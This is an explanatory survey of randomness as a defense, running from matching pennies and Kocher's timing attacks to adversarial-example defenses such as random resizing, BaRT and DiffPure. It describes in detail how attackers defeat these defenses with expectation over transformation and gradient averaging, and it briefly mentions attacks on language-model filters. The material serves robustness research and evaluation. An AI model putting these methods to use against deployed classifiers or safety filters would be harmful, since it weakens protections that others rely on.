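# Randomness as a safeguard, from image defenses to AI control

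## What a random choice can and cannot hide

A randomized safeguard leaves part of a defender's behaviour to chance so that an adversary cannot predict it. For example, inspectors turn up at a factory without notice. The operator of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, may resize each picture by a random amount before classifying it. Researchers in AI control, who study how to keep AI systems safe to use even if those systems are trying to cause harm, propose checking a random share of what a system does. The adversary can be the party under inspection, an outside attacker or the AI system itself. The basic reasoning about when chance helps predates these uses and comes from game theory, the theory of algorithms and cryptography.

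### Matching pennies and the order of moves

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal their coins together. The adversary wins a penny from the defender if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. A defender who always shows heads loses every round to an adversary who knows it. The defender also loses every round with a more complicated rule, such as alternating heads and tails or following the digits of pi, once the adversary has worked it out.

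If the defender tosses a fair coin and the adversary shows heads with probability q, the chance of a match is ½q + ½(1 − q), which is ½ for any q. The defender therefore wins half the rounds on average, even against an adversary who knows that the defender is tossing a fair coin. An adversary can exploit a biased coin. If it lands heads 60% of the time, an adversary who always shows heads wins 60% of the rounds.

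A fair coin is the defender's best choice only because every result moves the same number of pennies. Suppose instead that a match on heads costs the defender seven pennies, and every other result still moves one. Against a fair coin, an adversary who always shows heads now gains three pennies a round on average. The defender does best to show heads one time in five. The adversary then gains an average of 0.6 pennies a round by showing heads (a fifth of seven, less four fifths of one) and the same by showing tails, so knowing the odds doesn't help it choose. People are bad at producing such odds themselves. In laboratory games they switch between heads and tails too often, and a practised opponent can predict them more than half the time, which is a reason to leave the choice to a coin or a computer.

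The guarantee also depends on the order of moves. If the adversary can set its coin after seeing the defender's toss, it can copy the toss and win every round, even if the defender's coin is fair. A draw is one outcome of the defender's random choice, and commitment is the moment after which the adversary can no longer change its action. The defender has to hide the draw until commitment and can publish it afterwards. An adversary that can withdraw a failed attempt without penalty and try again has not really committed, and can keep trying until the draw is favourable.

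A defender can make a fresh random draw each time or use a fixed one, where a stored number called a seed makes the computer repeat the same outcome. An adversary who has watched one run with a fixed seed can predict the next, just as if the defender always made the same choice.

The study of online algorithms, which must answer each request before the next one arrives, shows how much the order of moves can matter. A standard example is managing a cache, a small fast memory with room for K pages of data. When a program needs a page that is not in the cache, the algorithm has to fetch it and throw another page out. Theorists compare the number of fetches with the lowest number possible in hindsight. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, distinguished adversaries by what they see of the algorithm's random choices. An oblivious adversary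 knows the algorithm but must write out the list of requests before the algorithm makes its first random choice. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than K times the minimum number of fetches against this adversary, while the best randomized one achieves 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K times the minimum. For a cache of 100 pages, these factors are 100 and about 5.

The strongest adversary that Ben-David and colleagues consider picks each request after seeing the answers to the earlier ones, and works out its own lowest-cost answers once all the requests are made. They proved that randomization doesn't help against this adversary. If a randomized algorithm guarantees some cost ratio, some deterministic algorithm guarantees it too. The proof treats the problem as a game between the adversary and the algorithm. A randomized algorithm amounts to a random choice among deterministic ones. If the adversary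 had a strategy that drove every deterministic algorithm above the guaranteed cost, the same strategy would drive the randomized algorithm's average above it, breaking the guarantee. So the adversary has no such strategy. One side must have a winning strategy in a game of this kind, so the algorithm's side has one, and that strategy is itself a deterministic algorithm.

Even under the theorem, some past draws are harmless to reveal. In matching pennies with a fresh coin toss each round, a complete record of past rounds does not help an opponent in the next one. But a cache still holds the pages that earlier draws left in it, so an adversary who has seen those draws knows which page is missing now.

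### Averaging and the cost of noise

Hiding each draw until commitment is not enough against an adversary that only needs to know the draws' average effect. Suppose each measurement returns the quantity it wants to learn plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, a measure of the error's typical size. If each measurement uses a fresh, independent draw, the errors partly cancel when averaged. The sum of n such errors has variance (the square of the standard deviation) nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n², leaving σ²/n, so the typical error of the mean is σ/√n.

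If the noise has standard deviation σ, the adversary needs (σ/e)² measurements to reach a chosen precision e. Making the noise ten times as large means the adversary needs a hundred times as many measurements, but the number stays finite. Defeating randomness this way is called averaging out, and it requires fresh draws, since an error that repeats exactly does not cancel. A fixed draw still doesn't hide the differences between measurements, because the constant error drops out when the adversary subtracts one from another. Averaging out also requires that the average still reveal the quantity the adversary wants, which a defender can sometimes prevent.

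Cryptography has a clear example of both outcomes. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) describes how to find a secret key by measuring how long a computer takes to use it. RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two widely used cryptographic methods, raise a number y to a secret power x and keep the remainder after division by a public number n. A simple program goes through the binary digits of x in turn, squaring a running result at every digit and multiplying it by y only where the digit is 1. The time each multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers involved.

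An attacker who knows y can calculate how long the early steps would take if the next digit were 1, and how long if it were 0. The attacker subtracts each prediction from the measured total time for many different messages. The remaining times vary less if the guess is correct, because the subtraction removes some of the variation, and more if it is wrong, because the subtracted number is unrelated. The attacker keeps the guess that leaves less variation and moves on to the next digit. A mistake soon becomes visible because later subtractions stop reducing the variation.

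Kocher tried this on a 120-MHz Pentium computer. One full operation took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of a millisecond. With only 250 accurate measurements, the comparison favoured the correct guess in 88.5% of trials, a little above the 84% the theory predicted.

An obvious defense is to add a random delay to each operation. This makes any single measurement nearly useless, but the attacker can collect more of them, and the number required grows roughly with the square of the noise. Kocher gives the example of a system whose times have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and which can be broken with 1,000 measurements. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second, 100 times as large, raises the number required to about 100² × 1,000, or ten million. The delay would have to average several seconds to vary that much. Kocher grants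 that ten million measurements is probably more than most attackers can gather, but judges the margin inadequate by the usual standards of cryptography. Legitimate users would also have to wait through every delay.

Kocher recommends blinding, which puts the randomness inside the computation. Before each operation, the computer multiplies the input y by a secret random number v, so that the slow step works on yv instead of y. Raising yv to the power x gives yˣvˣ, and multiplying by the inverse of vˣ leaves the right answer, yˣ. (All of this is arithmetic on remainders modulo n.) The attacker still knows y and can still time the operation, but no longer knows which number went through the slow step, and so cannot predict how long any part of it should have taken. More measurements do not help, because blinding removes the link between predicted and measured times, whereas random delays only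 hid it under noise.

Two of Kocher's cautions matter well beyond cryptography. The first is that the random numbers must not be reused, because timing attacks could uncover them and then the key. Computing a new blinding number and its correction is slow, so Kocher suggests squaring both before each use, which takes little computation. The second is that blinding hides only what depends on the input. The average time of an operation remains visible, and an attacker can infer from it how many of the key's binary digits are 1s. Randomly changing the exponent as well can mask that count. Kocher also notes that blinding does not prove a system secure, since a maliciously designed chip could produce times with telltale spikes.

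### Adversarial examples

In machine learning, the adversary usually wants to cause an error. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For example, a changed photograph of a cat might still look like a cat to any person, but the model labels it a truck. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces demonstrations against spam filters back to 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) extended the problem to the deep networks used for images. It also raised the question of why these networks do well on ordinary test pictures when virtually every such picture has an adversarial example close to it. One possible explanation it gives is that adversarial examples are extremely improbable, so ordinary testing almost never runs into them.

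Random testing is a bad guide to what an adversary can do. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial changes as small but deliberately worst-case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker with a copy of the network can instead compute the gradient, which gives, for every number in the image, how much a tiny increase would change the network's error. The attacker moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the error, trims the total change back to the permitted size, and repeats. The attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used between 100 and 10,000 such steps. If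 the classifier is randomized, each gradient depends on the random draw, but the attacker can average the gradients over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation.

Researchers mostly use two measures for the size of a change to an image. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single number in the image. The ℓ2 size is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. Changing all of them by 0.031, about 8 steps on a scale of 256 levels, gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.031 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.7. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 on both measures. The faint change to the whole picture is therefore larger by ℓ2 but much smaller by ℓ∞, and a defense against one kind of change may not work against the other.

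Real attackers do not respect either limit. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing webpage detector, which found that attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Carlini and colleagues accept that limiting attacks to small changes matches real threats poorly. They defend such limits in research because they are precise enough to test against, and because a system that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defenses, likewise treats resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

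A size limit is one part of a threat model, which states what the adversary knows, what it may change and how often it may try. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the whole model and the whole defense. For randomized defenses, Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker, like a player in matching pennies, knows the distribution of the random draws but not the draw the defender will make at test time. In a black-box attack, the adversary can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. The case for white-box testing is that a defense that survives the better-informed attacker also survives the other, while the reverse does not hold. Although NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, white-box attacks remain the usual choice for rigorous tests, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes them in the same terms.

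The white-box assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a small secret is public. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace this secret and that an adversary who queries the system cannot extract it. Fresh randomness at the moment of classification is acceptable, as long as the attacker knows its distribution. Adding a single fixed random vector to every output is not acceptable, because the attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

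Evaluators report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the attacks the threat model allows. Athalye and colleagues trained an ordinary network that correctly classified 95% of unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They report a robust accuracy of 47% on the same collection for a network trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels, when the attacker could change each number in an image by up to 0.031. This figure is an upper bound, since a better attack may lower it. Robust accuracy is harder to measure for a randomized classifier, because the same altered image can fool it on one draw and fail on the next. If an image fools the classifier on 30% of draws, the classifier is right 70% of the time when the attacker can submit the image once. With ten submissions and a fresh draw for each, the probability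 of at least one error is 97%.

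## Random resizing and padding of images

One of the simplest ways to add randomness to an image classifier is to randomly change each image's size and position just before the network processes it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, proposed this as a defense against adversarial examples. They reasoned that an attacker who adjusts an image over many small steps fits the change closely to one network and one exact alignment of the pixels. Resizing the image slightly could disrupt that fit, and the attacker could not account for a random resizing in advance.

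### The defense and its 12,528 patterns

The pictures came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and measured 299 by 299 pixels. For each one, the defense picks a random whole number from 299 to 330, resizes the picture to that many pixels on each side, places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 pixel square, and fills the rest with zeros. A 330-pixel picture fits into the square in 2 × 2 = 4 positions, and a 299-pixel picture fits in 33 × 33 = 1,089. Adding up the positions for all 32 sizes gives 12,528 patterns. The defense picks a new size and position for every classification, and the network needs no retraining. On 5,000 images that four standard networks all classified correctly, each network got at least 97.3% right after random resizing and padding.

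The defense worked very well against an attacker who did not know about it. Xie and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong multi-step method, on the Inception-v3 classifier. The altered images reduced its accuracy to 0%, but with random resizing and padding the same network classified 96.9% of them correctly. In another test, enlarging the altered images by one pixel, with no randomness, raised accuracy from 2.6% to 97.8%. Attacks of this kind were so fragile that almost any change to the image broke them, even one the attacker could have predicted.

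Xie and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defense and built images to fool the model under 21 fixed patterns at once, covering five sizes with up to five positions each. Inception-v3's accuracy was 62.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 32.8% under a cruder attack that takes one large step and changes each number in the image by up to 10 levels out of 256. The researchers accepted that an attack on all 12,528 patterns would be stronger, but called it "computationally impossible" because it would take extremely long and might never settle on an image.

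A contest at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference then pitted 107 defenses against 156 attacks. Xie and colleagues entered a network trained on adversarial examples, with their random layers added, and came second with a score of 0.924. The same network without the random layers scored 0.773 and came 56th. Their entry averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns for each image. Every defense faced images from the same set of attacks, so the score is weak evidence of how well this one would work against an attacker who tailors images to it.

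### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues built the tailored attack in 2018. An attacker only has to raise the network's average error over the 12,528 patterns, and can estimate that average from a modest random sample instead of working through every pattern.

Suppose there were only two patterns. Brightening one pixel slightly raises the network's error by 3 units under one pattern and lowers it by 1 unit under the other. The average error then rises by (3 − 1)/2 = 1 unit, which is the average of the two separate effects. The same holds for any number of patterns and for all pixels at once. If L(t(x)) is the network's error on image x after a random transformation t, and E stands for the average over the draws of t, then

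∇E[L(t(x))] = E[∇L(t(x))],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the original image. The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. Expectation over transformation uses this rule as follows.

1. The attacker draws a handful of random patterns from the distribution that the defender uses.
2. For each pattern, the attacker resizes and pads the current image, runs it through the network, and computes the gradient back through the padding and resizing to the original 299-pixel image.
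3. The attacker averages these gradients, takes a step in the resulting direction as in an ordinary attack, and starts again with fresh patterns.

As with repeated timing measurements, the number of draws and how much they vary matter far more than the total number of patterns, just as an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. Carlini and colleagues warn defenders that an exponentially large set of random choices may not make an attack exponentially harder, because an image that fools a moderate number of draws will often fool new ones too. But the draws have to keep changing during the attack. Athalye and colleagues found that the earlier attack on 21 fixed patterns had overfitted, producing images that suited those patterns but not the rest.

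They reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% with changes of at most 0.031 to each number in the image. The original 32.8% came from a test that allowed larger changes, of up to 10 levels. They also picked a wrong class at random for each image and made the network choose it, which is harder than causing any error. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all 10 random draws. If the network had kept even a 1% chance of answering correctly on each draw, the attack would have failed on about a tenth of the images.

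The defender made a fresh random draw each time and hid it until the attacker had committed to an image, as matching pennies requires. Hiding the draw did not help, because the attacker could find an image that beat practically every possible draw. Matching pennies has no such move, since anything the adversary plays loses to one of the defender's two choices.

The attack took 1,000 steps with 30 patterns each, or 30,000 gradients per image. Athalye and colleagues do not count the computation an attack requires as protection. If two defenses are otherwise equally robust, they do not consider one more robust because it takes ten seconds to fool instead of one.

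The location of the randomness in the system makes little difference. Stochastic activation pruning, which Dhillon and colleagues proposed in 2018, leaves the image unchanged and sets some of the network's internal values to zero at random, scaling up the others to compensate. Dhillon and colleagues had tested it only against attacks that took one step along one gradient, but a single gradient is a poor guide when every gradient depends on a random draw. Athalye and colleagues added up 10 gradients at each step, each with its own draw, and fixed a numerical fault that made some gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% with changes of up to 0.015 and to 0% with changes of up to 0.031. When an attack counted as successful only if the network erred on all 10 of 10 draws, accuracy was still below 10% at the larger limit.

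### The Barrage of Random Transforms

One possible reply was to use far more randomness. In 2019 Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms, or BaRT, which applies randomly chosen transformations to each picture in a random order. These include noise, blurring, color changes, cropping and JPEG compression, each with a random strength. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes BaRT as an answer to expectation over transformation and says that picking k transformations out of n allows n!/(n − k)! possible sequences. Picking 5 out of 25 gives about 6.4 million, before counting the random strengths. Raff and colleagues reported a robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defenses.

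Three years later, *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) showed that BaRT had seemed more robust than it was because it was tested with a weak attack. Some of BaRT's transformations, such as JPEG compression, round numbers off and so have no useful gradient. Attackers usually get around this by running the real transformation forwards and using the gradient of a smooth substitute. In the original test, the substitutes were small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations, and the attack used them even for transformations that had useful gradients.

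The original code was not available, so Sitawarin and colleagues built their own version of BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 16/255. Accuracy was 52% under the attack with imitation networks, 36% under an attack that treated the transformations as having no effect on the gradient, and 25% under one that used true gradients wherever they existed. The imitation networks gave the weakest attack partly because each pixel in their output could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so they could not copy a crop, which can move parts of a 224-pixel picture much further than that.

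They then tried to build the best defense of this type, using 33 transformations that all had usable gradients and an automated search to tune their strengths. On Imagenette, it classified 89% of unaltered images correctly. The standard expectation over transformation attack reduced accuracy only to 71%, which would have made the defense look successful, but a better attack reduced it to 6%.

The better attack also followed an average gradient, but estimated it with less noise. It averaged the network's scores over the draws and then computed the error, whereas the standard method computes an error for each draw and then averages the errors. It also used momentum, which keeps part of the direction of earlier steps so that random deviations tend to cancel. Momentum with the standard error measure lowered accuracy to 23%, and the other changes without momentum lowered it to 51%, so the attack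 needed both.

Sitawarin and colleagues explain this with a result from optimization theory. For smooth, convex problems, the error of such a search after T steps is on the order of 1/T + σ/√T, where σ measures how much the gradients vary between draws. If σ doubles, the attacker needs four times as many steps to keep the second term the same size, which is the same square law that applies to random delays against timing attacks. A neural network's error is not convex, so the formula is only a guide, but extra randomness did slow the attack. An attack on an ordinary network usually gets close to the best known result in ten steps, whereas this one took more than a thousand to level off.

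Randomness can mislead an evaluator who stops early. AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, left the tuned defense with 85% accuracy on Imagenette. The package usually stops attacking an image as soon as the network misclassifies it once. This makes sense for a classifier that always gives the same answer for the same image, but a randomized classifier may have made the mistake only because of one unlucky random draw.

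On CIFAR-10, the tuned defense did better. It kept 30% accuracy under the strongest attack with changes of up to 8/255, while an ordinary network fell to 0%. Networks trained on adversarial examples, without randomness, kept 45% to 47%. Combining the two approaches lowered this to 41%. On Imagenette, the combination kept only 9%, compared with 33% to 37% for adversarial training alone.

### The trade-off with tolerance

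Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) asked in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* why these defenses keep failing, and found that many early ones had too little randomness to hinder even a standard attack. Using only one random draw per step, their attack fooled random resizing and padding on every image with 200 gradients, compared with the 30,000 Athalye and colleagues had used. It also fooled stochastic activation pruning on every image, with 500 gradients instead of 5,000. An attack that takes many small steps gets a new draw at each one, so it averages over the draws without needing several per step.

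Averaging within each step helps the attacker when there is more randomness. Gao and colleagues tested this on a classifier that adds strong random noise to every pixel, and allowed the attacker 1,000 gradients per image. The attack fooled the classifier on 40.3% of images when it used 100 steps with 10 draws each, compared with 34.8% when it used 1,000 steps with one draw each.

More randomness also makes pictures harder for the network to recognize, so defenders usually train it on transformed pictures until it tolerates them. But if the network gives the same answer whichever transformation the defender draws, including none at all, an attacker can ignore the transformations and attack the plain network. Gao and colleagues call this tolerance "invariance" and argue that the defense loses its benefit as invariance grows.

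They prove this for a very simple case. Each input is a single number x from one of two equally common classes. Inputs in the positive class follow a normal distribution with mean +1, and inputs in the negative class follow one with mean −1. Both distributions have variance 1. The best classifier labels x positive when it is above zero. An adversary may move x by up to ε in either direction.

The defense adds a random number θ to x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. At first the classifier keeps its boundary at zero, although the defense shifts the inputs upwards by 1 on average. Training on shifted inputs then moves the boundary to 1. In the last stage, the defender classifies the same input many times with fresh draws and takes a majority vote. As the number of votes grows, the randomness cancels out, and the answer becomes the one the undefended classifier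 would have given. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.

| Classifier | Correct without an attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, old boundary | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, boundary moved by training | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
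| Random shift, moved boundary, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, which leaves out inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. On this measure, the random shift helps at first, but the gain shrinks with training and disappears with voting. They prove that, in this setting, the robustness added by the defense strictly decreases as invariance rises. In the last column, which covers all inputs, the classifier with a random shift gets fewer right under attack than the classifier with no defense, because it makes so many mistakes even without an attack. Gao and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to these added errors.

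Gao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real networks, using Imagenette and a version of BaRT with up to six transformations. The network classified each picture 500 times and took the majority vote, and the attacker could change each number in the image by up to 8/255. Before any training on transformed pictures, the network often misclassified them, and the attack succeeded less often. After training, accuracy without an attack rose above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. They also tested the network at intervals during training, and the two figures rose together. Random noise gave a similar but milder result. With strong noise, an attacker could hardly ever force a chosen wrong answer before the network was trained on noisy pictures, but succeeded much more often afterward.

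The proof covers one-dimensional inputs and an attacker who knows the distribution of the random draws. The experiment used six transformations because training with all 25 would have taken too much computation. Still, the argument explains why adding more transformations was a poor strategy. A defender who wants a usable classifier has to use training or voting to remove most of the variation that hindered the attacker. The contest entry that averaged 30 patterns had already removed some of this variation.

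Gao and colleagues do see a use for random transformations against attackers who know little about them and can submit only a few queries. In a blog post, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, they report no evidence that the transformations help in the white-box setting. Attackers limited to queries can also average out the randomness if they can submit the extra queries. In tests reported in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), an attacker repeated each query up to 10 times and averaged the answers. The attack succeeded on almost 80% of images against one earlier randomized defense and on about 70% against two others. The paper's own defense, which randomly rescales the network's output scores, held up better in these tests.

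### Newer defenses, 2024 to 2026

Expectation over transformation is now a routine test, and researchers still propose randomized defenses that seem to pass it. A prominent recent one, called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, feeds a network several copies of a picture at different resolutions, each with random noise, and combines predictions from several of its layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They used only known techniques, with up to 100 draws per step. (The first version of their report contained a bug that allowed changes ten times too large. These are the corrected figures.)

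To find out what was obstructing earlier attacks, Zhang and colleagues plotted how the network's error varied with small changes to an image. The surface was full of spikes with fresh random draws and much smoother with a fixed draw. Carlini and colleagues had recommended a similar check, in which the evaluator first attacks the system with the draw fixed. If that attack fails, it is probably faulty, and its failure against the full defense is weak evidence that the defense works. Randomness was only part of the obstruction here. Most of the fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came before Zhang and colleagues began averaging over draws, largely because they built the attack using a simple average of the layers' predictions instead of the network's original rule for combining them.

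Guesmi and Shafique (2025) argue in *DRIFT* that averaging gradients over random draws defeats most randomized defenses because the gradients point in similar directions whatever the draw, so their average is a good guide for the attacker. In their tests, BaRT kept between 0% and 11% accuracy against averaged gradients. Their own defense passes each picture through one of four small filters, trained so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, four networks protected this way kept between 48% and 57% accuracy. They kept no more than 10% when the filters were trained without the part that separates the gradients.

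This is more promising than adding transformations, because it tries to prevent any one small change from fooling most of the filters at once, which is what averaging depends on. It also makes the secrecy of the draw nearly irrelevant. With four filters, an attacker can compute the exact average at every step, so the defense holds only if no such change exists. Guesmi and Shafique's proof does not establish this, because it covers changes built against a single filter and then tried on the others, while an attacker who averages builds against all of them together. Their attacks ran for 40 steps, whereas Sitawarin and colleagues needed over a thousand to expose a defense whose gradients varied widely. The accuracy figures are therefore best read as upper bounds until someone else has attacked the system thoroughly.

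The same caution applies to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which reports that another randomized network kept 76.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack that could change pixel values by up to 8/255. The attack averaged five draws at each of 100 steps. Accuracy was 79.8% after 10 steps and 76.5% after 50, so it was still falling slowly at the end.

A more recent defense uses random resizing against attacks that increase a network's computation. Some image networks save computation by discarding unimportant parts of a picture, and an attacker can alter the picture so that the network keeps them. *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) counters this by resizing each picture at random by up to 10%, smoothing it and compressing it. In one network, the attack raised the work per picture from 3.12 to 3.98 billion operations, and the defense reduced it to 3.26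 billion. The defense also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 83.5% to 76.5%. Goyal and colleagues tested an attack designed for the unprotected network. For an attacker who knows about the resizing, they argue only that expectation over transformation would make the attack require much more computation, the kind of argument Athalye and colleagues rejected in 2018.

*TTP* (2025) describes a way to detect adversarial examples using padding that isn't random. It pads a picture and checks how far the network's internal description of it changes. With plain black padding, the method correctly identified 98.5% of pictures as altered or unaltered, compared with 95% with random padding. Attackers also use random resizing and padding. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) lists it among the standard ways to stop an adversarial example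 from fitting one network too closely, so that it also fools networks the attacker has never seen.

Attacks on language models are still too weak to show whether randomness makes the models robust. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that cut robustness to nearly 0% for most of the fixed defenses it was tried on. Against filters that first mask or replace random pieces of the text, the same attack left robustness above 60%. According to the paper, the true figure for these filters is probably quite low, and attacks miss many harmful inputs because the randomness obstructs the search for them. The paper recommends pairing such tests with certificates, which prove a lower limit on robustness against any attack.

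## Denoising with random noise, and the same defenses with a fixed seed

Random resizing moves an attacker's change around the picture without removing it. Other defenses try to remove the change by covering it with random noise and then cleaning the picture with a generative model, a network that has learned what real pictures look like. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes the best known of these, DiffPure. Its first results were far better than those of random resizing. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of the protection comes from the cleaning and how much from the attacker not knowing the noise.

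### How diffusion purification works

DiffPure uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. In training, a computer adds random noise to pictures and the network learns to estimate that noise. The network can then generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DiffPure runs only part of this process. It first turns the submitted picture x into

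√a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where ε is a fresh draw of normally distributed noise, and a, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, adding a little fresh noise of its own along the way. Finally, an ordinary classifier labels the result.

Nie and colleagues proved that the statistical difference between altered and unaltered pictures shrinks as the noise grows. But too much noise destroys the content, so the cleaned picture may show something else. For CIFAR-10 pictures with small changes to every pixel, they added noise until the pictures were a tenth of the way to pure noise.

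DiffPure works with an existing classifier and, unlike many networks trained on adversarial examples, does not depend on one type of attack. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a network trained against small changes to every pixel kept 49.0% accuracy under that attack but only 4.8% under an attack that bends the picture slightly. DiffPure kept 70.0% accuracy under the first attack and 55.0% under the second.

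For their main tests, Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 512 images from each dataset, averaging its gradients over 20 random draws. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value, DiffPure had 70.6% robust accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. With CIFAR-10 changes of up to 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, DiffPure had 78.6%. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255 to each pixel value, it had 40.9%, compared with 37.9% for adversarial training.

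In a side experiment that foreshadowed the later dispute, Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising steps with an equivalent procedure that adds no noise during denoising. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures rose slightly, from 89.0% to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They suspected that removing this randomness had made the defense easier to attack.

### Estimates under stronger attacks

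An attacker who wants the gradient has to trace it back through every denoising step, which takes more memory as the number of steps grows. Nie and colleagues saved memory by solving a second equation that approximates the gradient. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks on denoising defenses to the memory required, the randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found that this approximation could make the defense look stronger than it was. Their attack used fewer, longer denoising steps, which made it practical to compute the gradients. Their estimate for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, again with changes of up to 8/255, was 46.8%.

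In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar figure by computing exact gradients through the whole defense. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.0% under an attack with 20 steps and 10 draws per step, and 48.9% under one with 200 steps and 20 draws. They also traced part of the original overestimate to AutoAttack counting a single wrong answer as a success. When they changed AutoAttack to check each candidate image 20 times and keep the one that fooled the defense most often, its accuracy estimate fell from 62.1% to 56.3%.

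The same pattern appeared on ImageNet with changes of up to 4/255. A purifier that Liu and colleagues trained kept 46.9% accuracy under the shorter attack and 35.3% under the longer one. The longer attack took about seven days on eight graphics cards for 1,024 images. Few researchers have the computing power to run a much longer attack, so even the lower figures may be too high.

### Attacks that know the noise

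Liu and colleagues tested what the randomness contributed by giving the attacker the exact noise the defense was about to use. They ran DiffPure's procedure on CIFAR-10 with a smaller diffusion model. The attack ran for 20 steps and could make changes of up to 8/255.

| Noise the attacker knew in advance | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.4% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.3% |
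| All of it | 16.8% |

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) traces the published estimates of DiffPure's robustness on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 46.8%, then to 45.8%, and finally to 16.8% once the randomness is controlled. But the final drop comes from a change in the threat model. The first three estimates are for an attacker who knows how the defender draws the noise but not the next draw, while the 16.8% is for an attacker who also knows the next draw. The 16.8% is also for the smaller model.

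Accuracy with known noise is still useful as a lower limit on accuracy with secret noise, because an attacker who knows the noise can do at least as well as one who does not, if both do the best they can. For the smaller model, the longest attack without knowledge of the noise left accuracy at 41.0%. Liu and colleagues put the lower limit at 16.8%, so the true accuracy with secret noise lies between these two figures, though a better attack could lower either one.

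Liu and Wei repeated the comparison with their own setup. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, accuracy was 71.9% under a plain gradient attack, 59.3% when the attack averaged over draws of the noise, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the noise. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the corresponding accuracies were 63.7%, 59.0% and 29.5%. The ImageNet figures are looser upper bounds because those attacks used a crude approximation, computing gradients as if the purifier left the picture unchanged.

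They also found that the remaining protection comes from shrinking the attacker's change. With the noise held fixed, the defense squeezed a cluster of slightly different pictures to about a quarter of its original radius. It did this even though cleaning moved the altered pictures further from the originals, with the typical ℓ2 distance on CIFAR-10 rising from 1.1 to 3.6. The shrinking still protects when the attacker knows the noise, and the protection grows with the number of noising steps. Accuracy with known noise was 0.1% after 10 steps, 23.7% after 100 and 35.3% after 150.

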